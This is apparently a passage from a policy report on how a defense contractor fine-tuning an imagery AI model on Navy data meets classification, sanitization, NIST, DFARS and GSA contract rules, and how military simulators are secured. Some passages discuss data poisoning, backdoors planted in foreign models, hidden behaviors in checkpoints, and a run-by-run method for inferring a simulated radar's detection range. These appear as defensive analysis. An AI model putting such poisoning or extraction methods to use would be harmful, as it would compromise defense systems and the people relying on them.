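No published rule settles whether weights trained on classified material are themselves classified, but the general rules suggest that they are. Executive Order 13526 on classification covers information in any physical form, which includes weights stored as numbers in a file. People who reuse classified material must carry its markings over to what they produce. The order calls this derivative classification and includes "generating in new form information that is already classified". An adapter that can reproduce a secret caption fits that description well.

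The argument is weaker for an adapter that has learned only a general skill. Suppose Pellworth fine-tuned on secret photographs of one harbor, and the model became slightly better at telling ships from waves. It might contain no fact that anyone could identify as secret. The order also tells officials who classify information for the first time not to do so if they have significant doubt about the need. But Pellworth's engineers aren't such officials, so they have to follow the markings on their sources and the guidance in the contract. They can't declare the result unclassified just because they doubt that anything leaked into it.

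Derivative classification also depends on people who may not understand it. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) reported that many clearance holders had never heard the term or couldn't explain it. An engineer who doesn't understand derivative classification might well copy an adapter off the cluster, thinking of it as software rather than classified material.

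A model trained only on unclassified data can still be classified. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Pellworth's imagery model, for example, might reveal which foreign ships the Navy has photographed most often, even though every picture is only CUI.

The most direct official guidance is ISOO (2026), a March notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the handling of both classified information and CUI. It prohibits agency staff from entering either kind into AI systems that connect to environments lacking the right approval. It also distinguishes systems that may change as they receive new data from those that stay fixed, but it does not explain how to classify a model that has learned from classified information. Instead, it refers agencies to the existing orders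 and regulations. Guidance that the NSA and partner agencies issued in May 2025 advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, but this advice does not cover the model's weights.

Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* states flatly that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. Everforth sells AI services to agencies, so this is a contractor's position and not a rule. It is the right starting point, but nobody has said what tests would justify a lower classification, whether a smaller model trained on a classified model's answers is also classified, or how to mark a file that mixes one secret image with a million unclassified ones.

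If Pellworth takes on the classified work, it should treat the adapter as classified at the highest level of any image in its training data, and ask the Navy to confirm this in the contract's classification guidance. It should also train a separate adapter for each restricted program. The adapters can share the same commercial model, and each analyst would use only those they have clearance for.

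### Cleaning up afterward

The duty to wipe media at the end of the CUI contract covers the training cluster as well as the repository. Images and captions remain on the cluster in cached data, crash files, logs and the experiment database. Turning off the power clears the accelerators' memory but not the disks.

NIST's guidelines on sanitizing media, SP 800-88, describe three levels of treatment: overwriting the data, using a stronger method that defeats laboratory recovery, and destroying the device. Destroying the encryption key can count as the stronger method if the disk encrypted everything from the start, which is another reason to turn on encryption before storing the first image.

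The rules for classified disks are much stricter. The NSA's rules call for grinding solid-state drives into tiny particles or burning them, so a company that uses its commercial cluster for a classified run shouldn't expect to get the drives back. A model's output can also make sanitization necessary. If a secret-level model produced top secret information, according to a 2024 blog post from Canisius University, the model itself would become top secret, and the operator would have to take it offline and start sanitizing the machine.

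Deleting data doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. If Pellworth discovers a batch of false captions after training, it has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw them. Training software normally shuffles the examples, which spreads the false captions through the whole run, so only the starting point is safe. This is tolerable with an adapter, because Pellworth can discard it and train another on the unchanged commercial model.

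Investigators would want the old checkpoints to see when a hidden behavior appeared, but security staff want as few copies as possible. Pellworth could keep a few encrypted checkpoints until the Navy accepts the model, and delete the rest after each run.

### Guidance and its legal force

Three sets of federal guidance deal with training pipelines more directly than SP 800-171 does, but each binds Pellworth only if the Navy puts it in the contract.

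NIST's SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adds AI practices to the agency's general guide on secure software development. It recommends that developers check data for poisoning and tampering before training on it, track where the data came from, and record which data has no known source. It also recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorized access and changes. These practices would fill the main gaps at Pellworth, but the document describes outcomes and leaves the method to the developer. NIST (2025) plans to map the practices to specific controls in SP 800-53, which would make them easier to write into a contract and test.

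The joint guidance of May 2025, *AI Data Security*, covers the data used to train and operate AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the three risks it addresses: compromised data from suppliers, deliberately poisoned data, and drift, which happens when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. If a foreign navy repaints its ships, for example, Pellworth's model will get worse even though nobody has tampered with it. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists the guidance's main recommendations as digital signatures on trusted revisions, provenance tracking, and trusted infrastructure. Signatures and provenance tracking address integrity, where SP 800-171 is weakest.

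NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. It plans four volumes of AI controls, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, then moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. In early December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed only a concept paper and an outline from January 2026. The project's new name follows an executive order of September 29, 2026 that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though older documents keep their titles. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 and says organizations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

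The Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, told Federal News Network in 2024 that his team's AI overlay was "a little bit more vague" than others, "but it's a start". Version 2 of the tailoring guide from DoD (2025) links AI security to the department's process for authorizing its own systems. The guide is therefore more likely to affect Pellworth's inference service, which needs an authorization, than the training cluster, which doesn't.

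### The predictive AI overlay at Pellworth

NIST's January outline (2026) covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI. One of its two examples is a model that uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. Pellworth's imagery model writes text, so the volume on generative AI will suit the model better once that volume exists, but most of the sample controls apply to both predictive and generative AI.

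| Control | What the outline suggests | At Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Separate identities for pipelines and services, limited to specific data and models | The training job can read the images and write checkpoints, but can't open released models |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Include frameworks, data pipelines and model settings | Record the exact libraries, image batches and settings for each run |
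| CM-4, impact analyses | Study small changes, which can alter a model's behavior | Repeat the ship-recognition tests after a library update |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes and at set intervals | Scan again when the supplier sends a new model |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | Don't deploy a model that misses its targets | Agree with the Navy on the share of ships the model may miss |
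| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Track interactions with all data sets | Alert security staff if someone edits captions after acceptance |

The outline gives detailed text for eleven controls, six of which go beyond the standard set for moderate-impact systems. It has two weaknesses for a company like Pellworth. First, it applies SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration, to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the assumption that theft may do less damage during development. Pellworth's training cluster holds the original images and every checkpoint, so it should have that control from the first day. Second, provenance, which the poisoning experiments suggest is essential, appears only in a list of controls that NIST might add.

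The outline is also written for organizations that already have the full moderate set from SP 800-53 in place. Pellworth's training cluster follows SP 800-171, which leaves out most of that set's integrity controls. If the Navy only wrote "apply the NIST overlay" into the contract, the overlay would depend on controls Pellworth doesn't have. The Navy should name the integrity and provenance controls it wants, including SI-7 and SR-4, and say that they apply to the training cluster.

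## Government data used for training, prompts and outputs

The controls on the training cluster keep outsiders away from the Navy's data, but they don't determine what Pellworth may do with it. Pellworth could meet all 110 requirements in SP 800-171 and still use the drone images to improve the model it sells to shipping firms. Only terms on use and ownership can prevent that, and the most detailed ones took effect in October 2026.

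### One image from delivery to deletion

In one example, the Navy delivers Pellworth a picture, marked as CUI, of a patrol ship at a pier in a foreign harbor. An annotator at the labeling firm captions it "patrol ship, two gun mounts, moored", and the picture and caption go into the training set. Months later, a Navy analyst gives the same picture to the finished service and asks where else the ship has appeared. The service returns four dates and two harbors, and saves a record of the exchange.

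| Stage | Owner | Marking | Who may see it | What Pellworth may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered image | Navy | CUI, with any limits on distribution | Authorized staff who need it for the contract | Use it for the contract |
| Labeled set | Navy for the images; the contract decides for the captions | CUI | The training team and the labeling firm | Train and test the Navy's model |
| Prompt | Navy | That of the image and text in it | The analyst, and support staff if necessary | Answer it |
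| Output | The contract decides | The strictest among its sources | Analysts allowed to see every source | Deliver it to the Navy |
| Log | The contract decides | That of any content it holds | Security staff and the Navy | Protect and repair the service |
| Leftover copies | Same as the original | Same as the original | Staff who wipe the media | Return or destroy them |

Ownership is more complicated than a table can show. Federal law gives the government no copyright in its own employees' work, so the Navy controls the picture through the contract and the CUI rules. Pellworth and its subcontractor created the captions. Under the standard DFARS data-rights clauses, a contractor normally owns the technical data and software it creates, and the government gets a license. If the Navy alone paid for the work, that license is unlimited, but Pellworth may also reuse the material as far as the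 CUI rules allow. The two sides could also disagree about whether ship captions are technical data. It is much easier to list captions, prompts, answers and logs in the contract and assign each an owner.

The marking has to follow the content. Only the agency that designated the information can lift its protection, so even a short caption describing a CUI picture may itself be CUI. An answer is harder to mark because the service assembles it from several pictures. If one of those is for federal employees only, an analyst who works for a contractor shouldn't see the answer. Pellworth should store each picture's marking beside it, have the service check the analyst's permissions against every source, and put the strictest marking on the result. Some harmless answers will get a CUI marking, which is annoying but easier to correct than leaving CUI unmarked.

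Logs are the most likely place for the Navy's data to remain after the contract ends, because engineers keep them for years and seldom read them. Pellworth should log each picture's identifier and hash instead of the picture. Investigators could then work out what an intruder saw, and the log wouldn't become a second copy of the collection.

Some prompts and answers may be federal records, which the Navy must keep for as long as its approved schedules require. When the contract ends, Pellworth should therefore export what the Navy wants and wait for written confirmation that the files open before destroying its own copies. To find similar ships, search software usually converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores the lists in an index. The index is easy to overlook, but Pellworth must destroy it too, because someone who has it can sometimes recover part of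 the original content.

### Harmless records that reveal something together

Records of how people use a model can reveal more together than separately, as can the compilations of unclassified items that officials can classify. Usage records also accumulate without anyone deliberately compiling them.

Daily usage totals can reveal where the Navy is focusing its attention, even to someone who hasn't read any of the questions. For example, analysts might normally ask the service 40 questions a day about one strait, then ask 600 a day for three days. A single log entry showing that somebody used 900 tokens at 2:14 a.m. would reveal nothing by itself.

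Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, calls this trail "data dust". A vendor's promise not to train on a customer's data covers only one use of it. The vendor can keep that promise and still retain, combine and study the usage records, which may reveal an agency's priorities, the gaps in its abilities or what it will want to buy next. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposes three questions for deciding whether such records need protection:

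1. Would the record be missing, or look different, if the government hadn't used the system under this contract?
2. Does it show something about the government's own work, beyond how well the system ran?
3. If no single record does, would the records together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities?

The daily totals for the strait clearly need protection under this test. A chart of processor temperatures is engineering data, but if the machines serve only the Navy, it also shows how hard the analysts are working. Whether a record needs protection therefore depends on the deployment as well as the type of record. Tillipman accepts this, and points out that contracting officers already use a framework to decide whether a price is "fair and reasonable".

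### When data reaches the wrong system

A spill happens when information ends up on a system not authorized to hold it, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a Navy clerk might leave one secret picture in a batch of 10,000 CUI ones, or a Pellworth engineer might paste some captions into a public chatbot to fix the spelling.

Under IR-9, the SP 800-53 control for information spills, the organization identifies the information, alerts the responsible people through a channel the spill hasn't affected, isolates the system, removes the information, and looks for other systems it may have reached. Instead, people tend to delete the file at once, which can destroy the evidence of where it went, or forward it to a colleague to ask whether it's really secret, which spreads it further. SP 800-171 requires contractors to handle incidents in general but has no separate spill procedure,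 so Pellworth should write one.

The secret picture causes more trouble if nobody notices it until after training. Before training, Pellworth has to find it on the intake server, in backups and at the labeling firm. After training, the picture has influenced the adapter and probably most of the checkpoints. The software trade association BSA argues in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) that a developer can't feasibly remove specific data from a trained model. Pellworth would have to train a new adapter, as it would after a batch of false captions, and it should treat the old one as classified until the Navy decides otherwise. Because Pellworth does classified work in the simulator, it must also report the suspected compromise to the government under Part 117.

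The captions in the chatbot are a smaller problem but harder to fix. Pellworth can ask the chatbot's provider to delete them, but it cannot check that this was done, and the provider has no obligations to the Navy. Blocking public chatbots inside the boundary helps prevent a repeat. Giving engineers an approved chatbot also helps, because people without a permitted tool tend to use public ones on their phones.

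### Limits in defense contracts and OMB's training rule

The main DFARS limit on disclosure is 252.204-7000. As codified, it forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about any part of the contract outside its own organization without the contracting officer's written approval, whether or not the information is CUI. It exempts information that was already public and some fundamental research. Sending a prompt to another company's model is arguably a release, so Pellworth should get approval before it uses any outside AI tool on the contract, even to summarize meeting notes. Pellworth must also put a similar limit in its subcontracts.

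A second clause, DFARS 252.227-7025, protects other companies. If the Navy gives Pellworth the drone maker's calibration software marked with a restrictive legend, Pellworth may use it only as the legend and the clause allow.

Neither clause directly addresses training. Pellworth could use the Navy's images to improve its shipping model without showing them to anyone, at least until it gave a customer the new weights. In April 2025, memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies' AI contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the results a system produces from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

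The memorandum binds agencies, so Pellworth has no duty until the Navy writes the ban into the contract. It also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. If the Navy classifies the imagery service that way, it has to supply its own training ban, which an official who assumed that OMB's rule applied everywhere could easily leave out. The memorandum's ban also covers only training, so Pellworth could still study the daily totals for the strait to decide what to sell the Navy next.

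### GSA's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) has gone much further with clause 552.239-7001. It covers large language models (LLMs), which GSA's March draft defined as generative models that answer prompts in natural language. Pellworth's imagery model writes text, so it would probably count as an LLM.

The clause is now in force through a class deviation, not as a codified regulation. Before that, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published in the Federal Register on June 17 at 91 FR 36559, invited comments on a revised draft until August 3. GSA said it would use the comments before taking further action, such as a deviation or formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on October 19, that contracting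 officers could use it earlier, and that they may add it to existing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which there is no date. GSA also scheduled a November 6 update to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

The Navy's direct contract with Pellworth follows the DFARS and doesn't contain this clause. But defense agencies also order through GSA's contracts, and BSA estimates that defense and intelligence agencies place a substantial share of those orders. Suppose the Navy had ordered the imagery service that way.

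GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the March draft of the proposed clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the June version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor supplies, or uses in performing the contract | LLMs that process government data, unless they sit in common commercial products or are incidental to the purchase |
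| Data ownership | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom developments | Same, but the contractor keeps its "background data" in its original form |
| Training ban | No use of government data to improve models for other customers or purposes | Substantially the same |
| "Eyes off" handling | People may look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the government can see a log of each access | Limits on human access remain |
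| Foreign control | American AI only, with no foreign components | Contractors maximize use of US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign parts allowed if they bring no foreign-control risk |
| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Same, plus known failures to follow the clause |
| Deletion | Delete data and custom developments at the end, and certify it in writing | Secure deletion remains |
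| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every "service provider" | Four supplier roles, each with its own flow-down clause |

In June, GSA dropped one of the most contested terms in the March draft. The term would have given the government a license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The June license covers only the work in the contract or order.

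The October version applies when the government is buying AI. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of a chatbot unless the government gets access to the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. However, GSA widened the scope in one respect by expressly including AI-enabled document and productivity tools. Will's account of the October version mentions no changes to the training ban, the eyes-off rule or the deletion duty.

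### Who owns the adapter, and what Pellworth may learn from it

Under the March text, custom developments include models that a contractor has fine-tuned for the government. The Navy would therefore own the adapter from the moment Pellworth created it, while the commercial model would still belong to its developer. Pellworth would have to treat the adapter as the Navy's confidential information and delete it when the contract ended. These terms are much worse for Pellworth than the DFARS terms, under which it would normally own what it built.

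BSA argued that the June definition was broad enough to capture ordinary product development. In its example, a company improves fraud detection for all its customers, makes small adjustments for an agency, and then can't safely use the feature elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the government claiming a general feature, but it is a weak reason to deny the Navy ownership of an adapter that it paid for and that Pellworth trained on Navy images. GSA's October text moves partway toward BSA's position. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, background data now includes intellectual property that a contractor developed independently of the contract, even if it didn't exist before the contract.

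Read literally, the training ban could forbid Pellworth to fine-tune on the Navy's images, which is the work the Navy is paying for. BSA raised this problem and presumed that GSA didn't intend it. The March draft also lets a contractor use government data to perform "the specific requirements of this contract", so the sensible reading permits the fine-tuning. Pellworth should still have the order expressly authorize it, so that permission doesn't depend on how the ban is interpreted.

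Tillipman raises a harder case. Suppose the Navy asks Pellworth to find out why analysts abandon searches, and Pellworth finds that they give up after ten seconds. The abandonment records are government data, but the finding that a search tool should answer within ten seconds reveals nothing about the Navy, and Pellworth might have learned it from a shipping firm. Tillipman found no rule in the June draft on whether Pellworth could then use that finding to speed up its commercial product.

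She suggests borrowing from the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. If the same people or systems handled government data and general product development, an agency could infer a prohibited use. The contractor could rebut this with dated product plans, separate teams or other proof that it developed the idea independently. This seems workable for a large vendor, but at Pellworth the same few engineers probably do both jobs. Pellworth would therefore have to rely on paperwork, and it should start dating its product plans now.

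### Usage records, human access and deletion

Both drafts included logs and metadata in the government's "data outputs". They excluded technical records such as token counts, but only if the records contained no "government usage context". Neither draft defined that phrase, so vendors would have had to decide for themselves which records were excluded.

BSA wanted telemetry excluded from the definition entirely. It argued that treating routine performance records as government data might force vendors to rebuild shared systems and would make it harder for them to detect intrusions. Those problems are real, but a blanket exclusion would also have excluded the daily totals for the strait.

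GSA sided mostly with Tillipman. The October definition is close to her three questions: it covers records that exist because the government used the LLM under the contract and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes her as "obviously thrilled", though she thinks a lot of work remains. One weakness she had identified in the June draft was that the vendor would classify the records first, inside its own systems, without having to document the decision. The Navy cannot easily challenge decisions it doesn't know about, so it should ask Pellworth for a list of the records Pellworth treats as technical, with reasons.

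Under the eyes-off rule, a Pellworth engineer couldn't browse yesterday's prompts to see why answers were slow, and would need a reason on record before opening one. BSA pointed out that the June draft let only companies in the four supplier roles process government data, which excluded ordinary hosting and support firms. BSA also pointed out that the draft didn't list security among the permitted uses. GSA now lets firms that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance handle the data, but only as far as the contract requires.

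Both drafts of the clause set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, followed by daily updates. The June draft set the same deadline for reporting any known failure to follow the clause, a duty BSA considered far too broad. Under that wording, Pellworth might have had to send a formal notice for delivering a document late. In October, GSA narrowed the duty to material violations.

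Deletion is still difficult in practice. BSA objected that vendors keep logs and backups for audits, lawsuits and FedRAMP, and that logs in shared systems mix many customers' records. The March draft also requires contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after an incident, so if a contract ended ten days after a breach, Pellworth would have conflicting duties to delete and preserve the logs. The draft lets the government direct otherwise in writing, and Pellworth should request that direction before it deletes anything.

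### Suppliers that never see the data

The June draft divided the supply chain into LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. Each role had its own supplementary clause, numbered 552.239-7001-1 to -4, which the prime contractor had to include in the supplier's contract. The company that trained Pellworth's commercial model would have been the developer, and Pellworth would have filled most of the other roles itself.

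This version was fairer than the March one, which made the prime contractor responsible for everyone, but it depended on the prime being able to get developers to sign. BSA called these terms "flow ups" because a small customer would dictate them to a much larger supplier that may not know its model is part of a federal contract. In a letter to GSA, three Republican senators similarly complained about primes' liability for companies with no direct relationship to any agency.

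The scheme made little sense for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model accepts a public license and may never contact the developer, so there is no subcontract to contain the clause. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the flow-down obligations for open-weight developers "unworkable" (PSC 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, quoted by Will, proposed a simpler principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

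GSA adopted roughly that principle. The October clause does not define the four roles, and it counts a company as a subcontractor only if the company processes, transmits or handles government data. Its terms flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the LLM. An open-weight developer that never receives a prompt has no duties under the clause. Neither does Pellworth's commercial supplier, as long as Pellworth runs the weights in its own environment. If Pellworth sent the analysts' questions to the supplier's servers instead, the supplier would handle government data and the flow-down terms would apply to it. They probably apply to the labeling firm too, because it handles the images and helps develop the model.

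This is the right result for a clause about data, but it leaves Pellworth to resolve questions about the model's origin and integrity on its own, because nobody upstream has to answer them. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and keep evidence that it did, such as signed attestations, but an open-weight publisher isn't a subcontractor.

### Foreign control and other objections

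The March ban on foreign components would have excluded much open-source software, which often has contributors in many countries. GSA softened the ban in June, but BSA still thought compliance could be impossible, because documentation often omits a model's origins and the draft set no point at which a model stops counting as derived from a foreign one. BSA proposed allowing foreign-origin models whenever the security and data protections are adequate. That would address stolen prompts but not a backdoor planted before the model reached the United States, so GSA had good reason to reject the proposal.

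The October text exempts prime contractors from passing down the foreign-control terms for open-source components and for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Contractors must still pass the terms down for models released with weights alone. The distinction is reasonable, since outsiders can inspect the data behind a fully open model, but most popular downloadable models don't meet the definition.

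Civil-liberties groups worried more about the government's power over models' answers than about the data terms. Both drafts included "unbiased AI principles", taken from an executive order, that required models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA removed most of that language in October, and vendors must now make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the new version leaves less room for political use but that officials could still pressure a vendor. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that contractors can't know what that phrase means. Her objection seems sound, because an agency could use the phrase to reject a model whose answers it disliked.

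Industry got much, but not all, of what it asked for. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA instead set a cap of 25% of the order's value on what a contractor may owe for shutting down a system after a termination for cause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thinks some terms could keep companies out of the federal market.

Once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses in the DFARS, section 1824 of the FY2026 defense act will stop it from requiring any other clause in subcontracts for commercial products or services. BSA argues that contracting officers who place defense orders through GSA would then be unable to require the flow-down terms, while civilian agencies using the same contract still could. If that reading is right, Pellworth's supplier could have duties when it handles the Coast Guard's prompts under a Homeland Security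 order, but none when it handles the Navy's.

### A proposed pilot on automated data security

Most of these duties depend on knowing what each file contains and where its copies are, and people track this poorly across millions of images and log entries. Section 234 of the FY2027 defense bill would set up a Pentagon pilot on automated data security for AI. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, so the Navy has no pilot to join yet, and Pellworth has to build the tracking into its own service.

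## Simulators used to train and test AI

The final tests of Pellworth's imagery model use a simulated coast defended by radars and missiles. The Navy supplies classified models of these defenses. The simulator calculates where a drone could fly and survive, renders the ships its camera would capture from there, and passes the images to the imagery model to caption. The Navy wants to know whether the imagery model can still recognize a warship from that distance.

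### Training people, testing products and training AI

| Use | What happens in a run | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training people | A crew fights a simulated enemy | Practice, a replay and a grade |
| Testing a weapon or a finished model | The product faces scenarios that the testers chose | Scores that support a decision to accept it |
| Training an AI system | Software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties and adjusts itself, often over millions of runs | A policy, the learned rule that chooses an action in each situation |

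Engineers call this trial-and-error method reinforcement learning. Pellworth's fine-tuning differs because its model learns from captions people wrote beforehand. Halldale's *New AI Training Tool Targets Air Combat* describes a commercial product from RTDynamics in which AI agents practice one-on-one dogfights. The product simulates flight, radar, electronic warfare and weapons.

The security rules for a simulator depend on the information in it, whatever its use, and one simulator often has several uses. The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is a government-owned facility where crews in cockpit simulators meet thousands of virtual friendly and enemy forces, according to NAVAIR's *Joint Simulation Environment*. It began as a way to finish testing the F-35 fighter. Some of the F-35's capabilities were "too sensitive to turn on during live flight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine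 (quoted in doc.surf's *joint simulation environment*). The JSE now trains pilots too, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* reports plans to expand from one site in Maryland to five "super sites".

The government is also adding AI to its own simulations. The Air Force's WarMatrix project connects existing simulations to reinforcement learning and language models, according to a briefing published by NTSA, a training and simulation association. The briefing lists "classification barriers" among the problems with wargaming today.

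### Why a simulator can be more sensitive than its documents

A simulator lets its user choose the conditions a foreign missile operates under and combine it with the other systems it might meet, whereas a report gives the missile's performance under conditions the writer chose. *Operational Training Environment* (Clark, 2023) lists the main parts of the JSE, including an American aircraft's own flight software, models of US weapons and countermeasures, enemy aircraft and missile models from military intelligence centers, and a model of an enemy air-defense network down to its operators' displays. Physics software computes how all of these affect one another.

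Suppose a simulated radar detects Pellworth's drone at some distance between zero and 400 kilometers. A user can put the drone at 200 kilometers, see whether the radar detects it, and halve the remaining interval with each new run. After nine runs the uncertainty is

400 ÷ 2⁹ ≈ 0.8 kilometers

Repeating this for 36 headings and ten altitudes takes 3,240 runs, or nine hours at ten seconds per run. The result is a map of the safe approaches to the coast, and no document may contain such a map. Realistic simulators include some randomness, so the user would need more runs, but the method still works.

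A country already knows the range of its own radar. If it stole an American simulator of that radar, it would learn how much American intelligence agencies know about the radar and where they are wrong.

Tampering can do as much harm as theft. If someone shortened the missile's range in the threat model, pilots would become overconfident, and an AI system trained in the simulator would learn to fly too close. It would then pass its tests, because the test simulator would contain the same error.

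### From the classification guide to a running system

The Navy program's security classification guide gives the classification of specific items of information, such as a radar's detection range. A guide written for documents may not cover the combined results of 3,000 runs. Pellworth should ask for entries on scenario files, logs, scores and trained models before it starts work under the contract's DD Form 254.

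Ordinary secret material requires an approved room with controlled entry. Intelligence from sensitive sources requires a sensitive compartmented information facility, built to stricter standards, and a special access program requires a facility approved for that program. The Korte Company included both types of facility when it built the JSE facility at Edwards Air Force Base in California. That building covers 72,000 square feet and cost $34.4 million, so a company of Pellworth's size would do better to use a government site.

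If Pellworth runs the simulator itself, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would normally have to authorize the computer system first. For a special access program, the program's own officials decide. Under the industrial security rules, the authorizing official can tailor the controls for special-purpose equipment, including flight simulators, when users can't change what the machine does. Pellworth is unlikely to get much relief from this, because its engineers will keep loading new models and scenarios.

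Accreditation is separate from security authorization. It is a judgment that a simulator's results are realistic enough to rely on for a particular use. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center, describes how officials verified, validated and accredited the JSE before the last F-35 test missions. Pellworth needs both the security authorization and an accreditation for testing an imagery model, because a simulator that is good enough to test a fighter might still render ships too crudely for that purpose.

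### What existing programs require

The Air Force has more than 2,400 training devices for over 50 platforms, many with their own configurations, and keeping each one scanned and patched is expensive. The Simulator Common Architecture Requirements and Standards program (SCARS) addresses this by providing shared hardware at each site, common security controls and a central security operations center. The center's first operational scan proved that the design works, according to AFLCMC's *SCARS conducts first operational vulnerability scan*.

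The SCARS program makes it easier to keep an authorization to operate (ATO) but doesn't replace one. *Simulator Common Architecture and Requirements (SCARS)* (Delgadillo and Baker, 2026) states the rule as "No ATO, no SCARS". A simulator must also meet the program's standards for hardware integration and common security controls, and pass tests before it connects to the operations center. The Air Force doesn't certify vendors' products as compliant, but it asks vendors for security patches and for licenses that work without an internet connection or a hardware key. These terms would also be sensible for any AI tool on a classified network.

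Access to AFSIM, the Air Force Research Laboratory's general simulation framework, depends mainly on a signed agreement. OrangeSlices AI's *USAF Solicitation* reproduces an Air Force notice that calls AFSIM "open-source", but the public can't simply download it. Agencies get it under a memorandum of understanding, and eligible defense companies under an information transfer agreement. The transfer agreement can benefit a company like Pellworth because, as Knapp explains in *Information Transfer Agreement enables AFRL software sharing with industry*, a company without one needs a contract to use the software and has to return it or move it to another contract when the first one ends.

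The agreement can also cover a classified version, according to AFRL (2022). A banner on AFSIM's map displays the scenario's classification and any limits on who may see it. The banner helps users avoid mistakes but can't stop someone from copying the scenario.

Much of AFSIM's sensitivity comes from what users connect to it. The June 2026 agenda of a simulation users' meeting included a session on having AFSIM directly call ESAMS, which simulates surface-to-air missiles (DSIAC, 2026). ESAMS has its own release agreement, the *Memorandum of Agreement for the Release of Government-Owned or Developed Software* (2024) from DSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored center that distributes government models. A company that joined the two would need permission for both and have to protect the combination at the level of the more sensitive one.

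The terms for BRAWLER, an Air Force simulation of air combat, are much more detailed. DSIAC's *BRAWLER Terms and Conditions* (2024) warns that the release may include secret information that may not be shared with foreign nationals, and that the recipient must safeguard this information under the industrial security rules. The recipient may use BRAWLER only for the contract named in the request, must give 30 days' notice before releasing it to a third party, and must return or destroy it when the agreement ends.

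The BRAWLER terms on modifications would matter most to an AI developer, because engineers often alter a simulator to make training faster. Any change the Air Force hasn't approved counts as unauthorized. The recipient may still use the altered copy, but must mark its results as coming from an uncontrolled version and may not correlate them with results from the official one. Pellworth therefore couldn't present scores from its fast copy as official test scores. The rule is strict, but it makes undisclosed tampering with a threat model less likely to affect an acceptance decision.

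Access to parts of the JSE works in a similar way. To get GRID, the software that computes the JSE's physical interactions, a company needs both a legitimate defense purpose, such as a contract that requires the software, and a completed license or research agreement.

### Separating modules and linking sites

Older Air Force simulators often mix weapon, sensor and flight models into custom code. SCARS plans to move these models into separate modules with standard interfaces, mainly so that programs can reuse modules and companies can compete to supply them. The same design can help with classification. Pellworth could keep the rendering and scoring code in its CUI environment, connect it to an invented air-defense module, and install the real module only on the classified system. Engineers without clearances could then fix most of the bugs.

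Smaller versions of the JSE also leave parts out. Clark describes a "JSE in a box" that has the threats, weapons and physics but not the aircraft's flight software or the cockpits. NTSA (2025) reports on FENIX, a smaller F-35 simulator that, judging by its name, emulates the flight software. The developers wanted to give more pilots more practice, but leaving out the real flight software also reduces what could be stolen from a site.

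Separating the modules no longer protects them once they run together. Even if a threat module returns only "detected" or "not detected", its detection range can be worked out in nine runs. Anything that can query the module freely or store its answers therefore has to be protected at the same level as the module.

A classified connection between sites over an outside network needs NSA-approved encryption, and the officials responsible for each site have to accept the risk from the other. If the sites operate at different classification levels, a cross-domain device checks each message and passes only permitted fields. For example, it might send an aircraft's position but remove its radar mode. Position alone can still reveal information, such as when an aircraft always turns back at the same distance from a missile battery.

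### Export limits on simulation software

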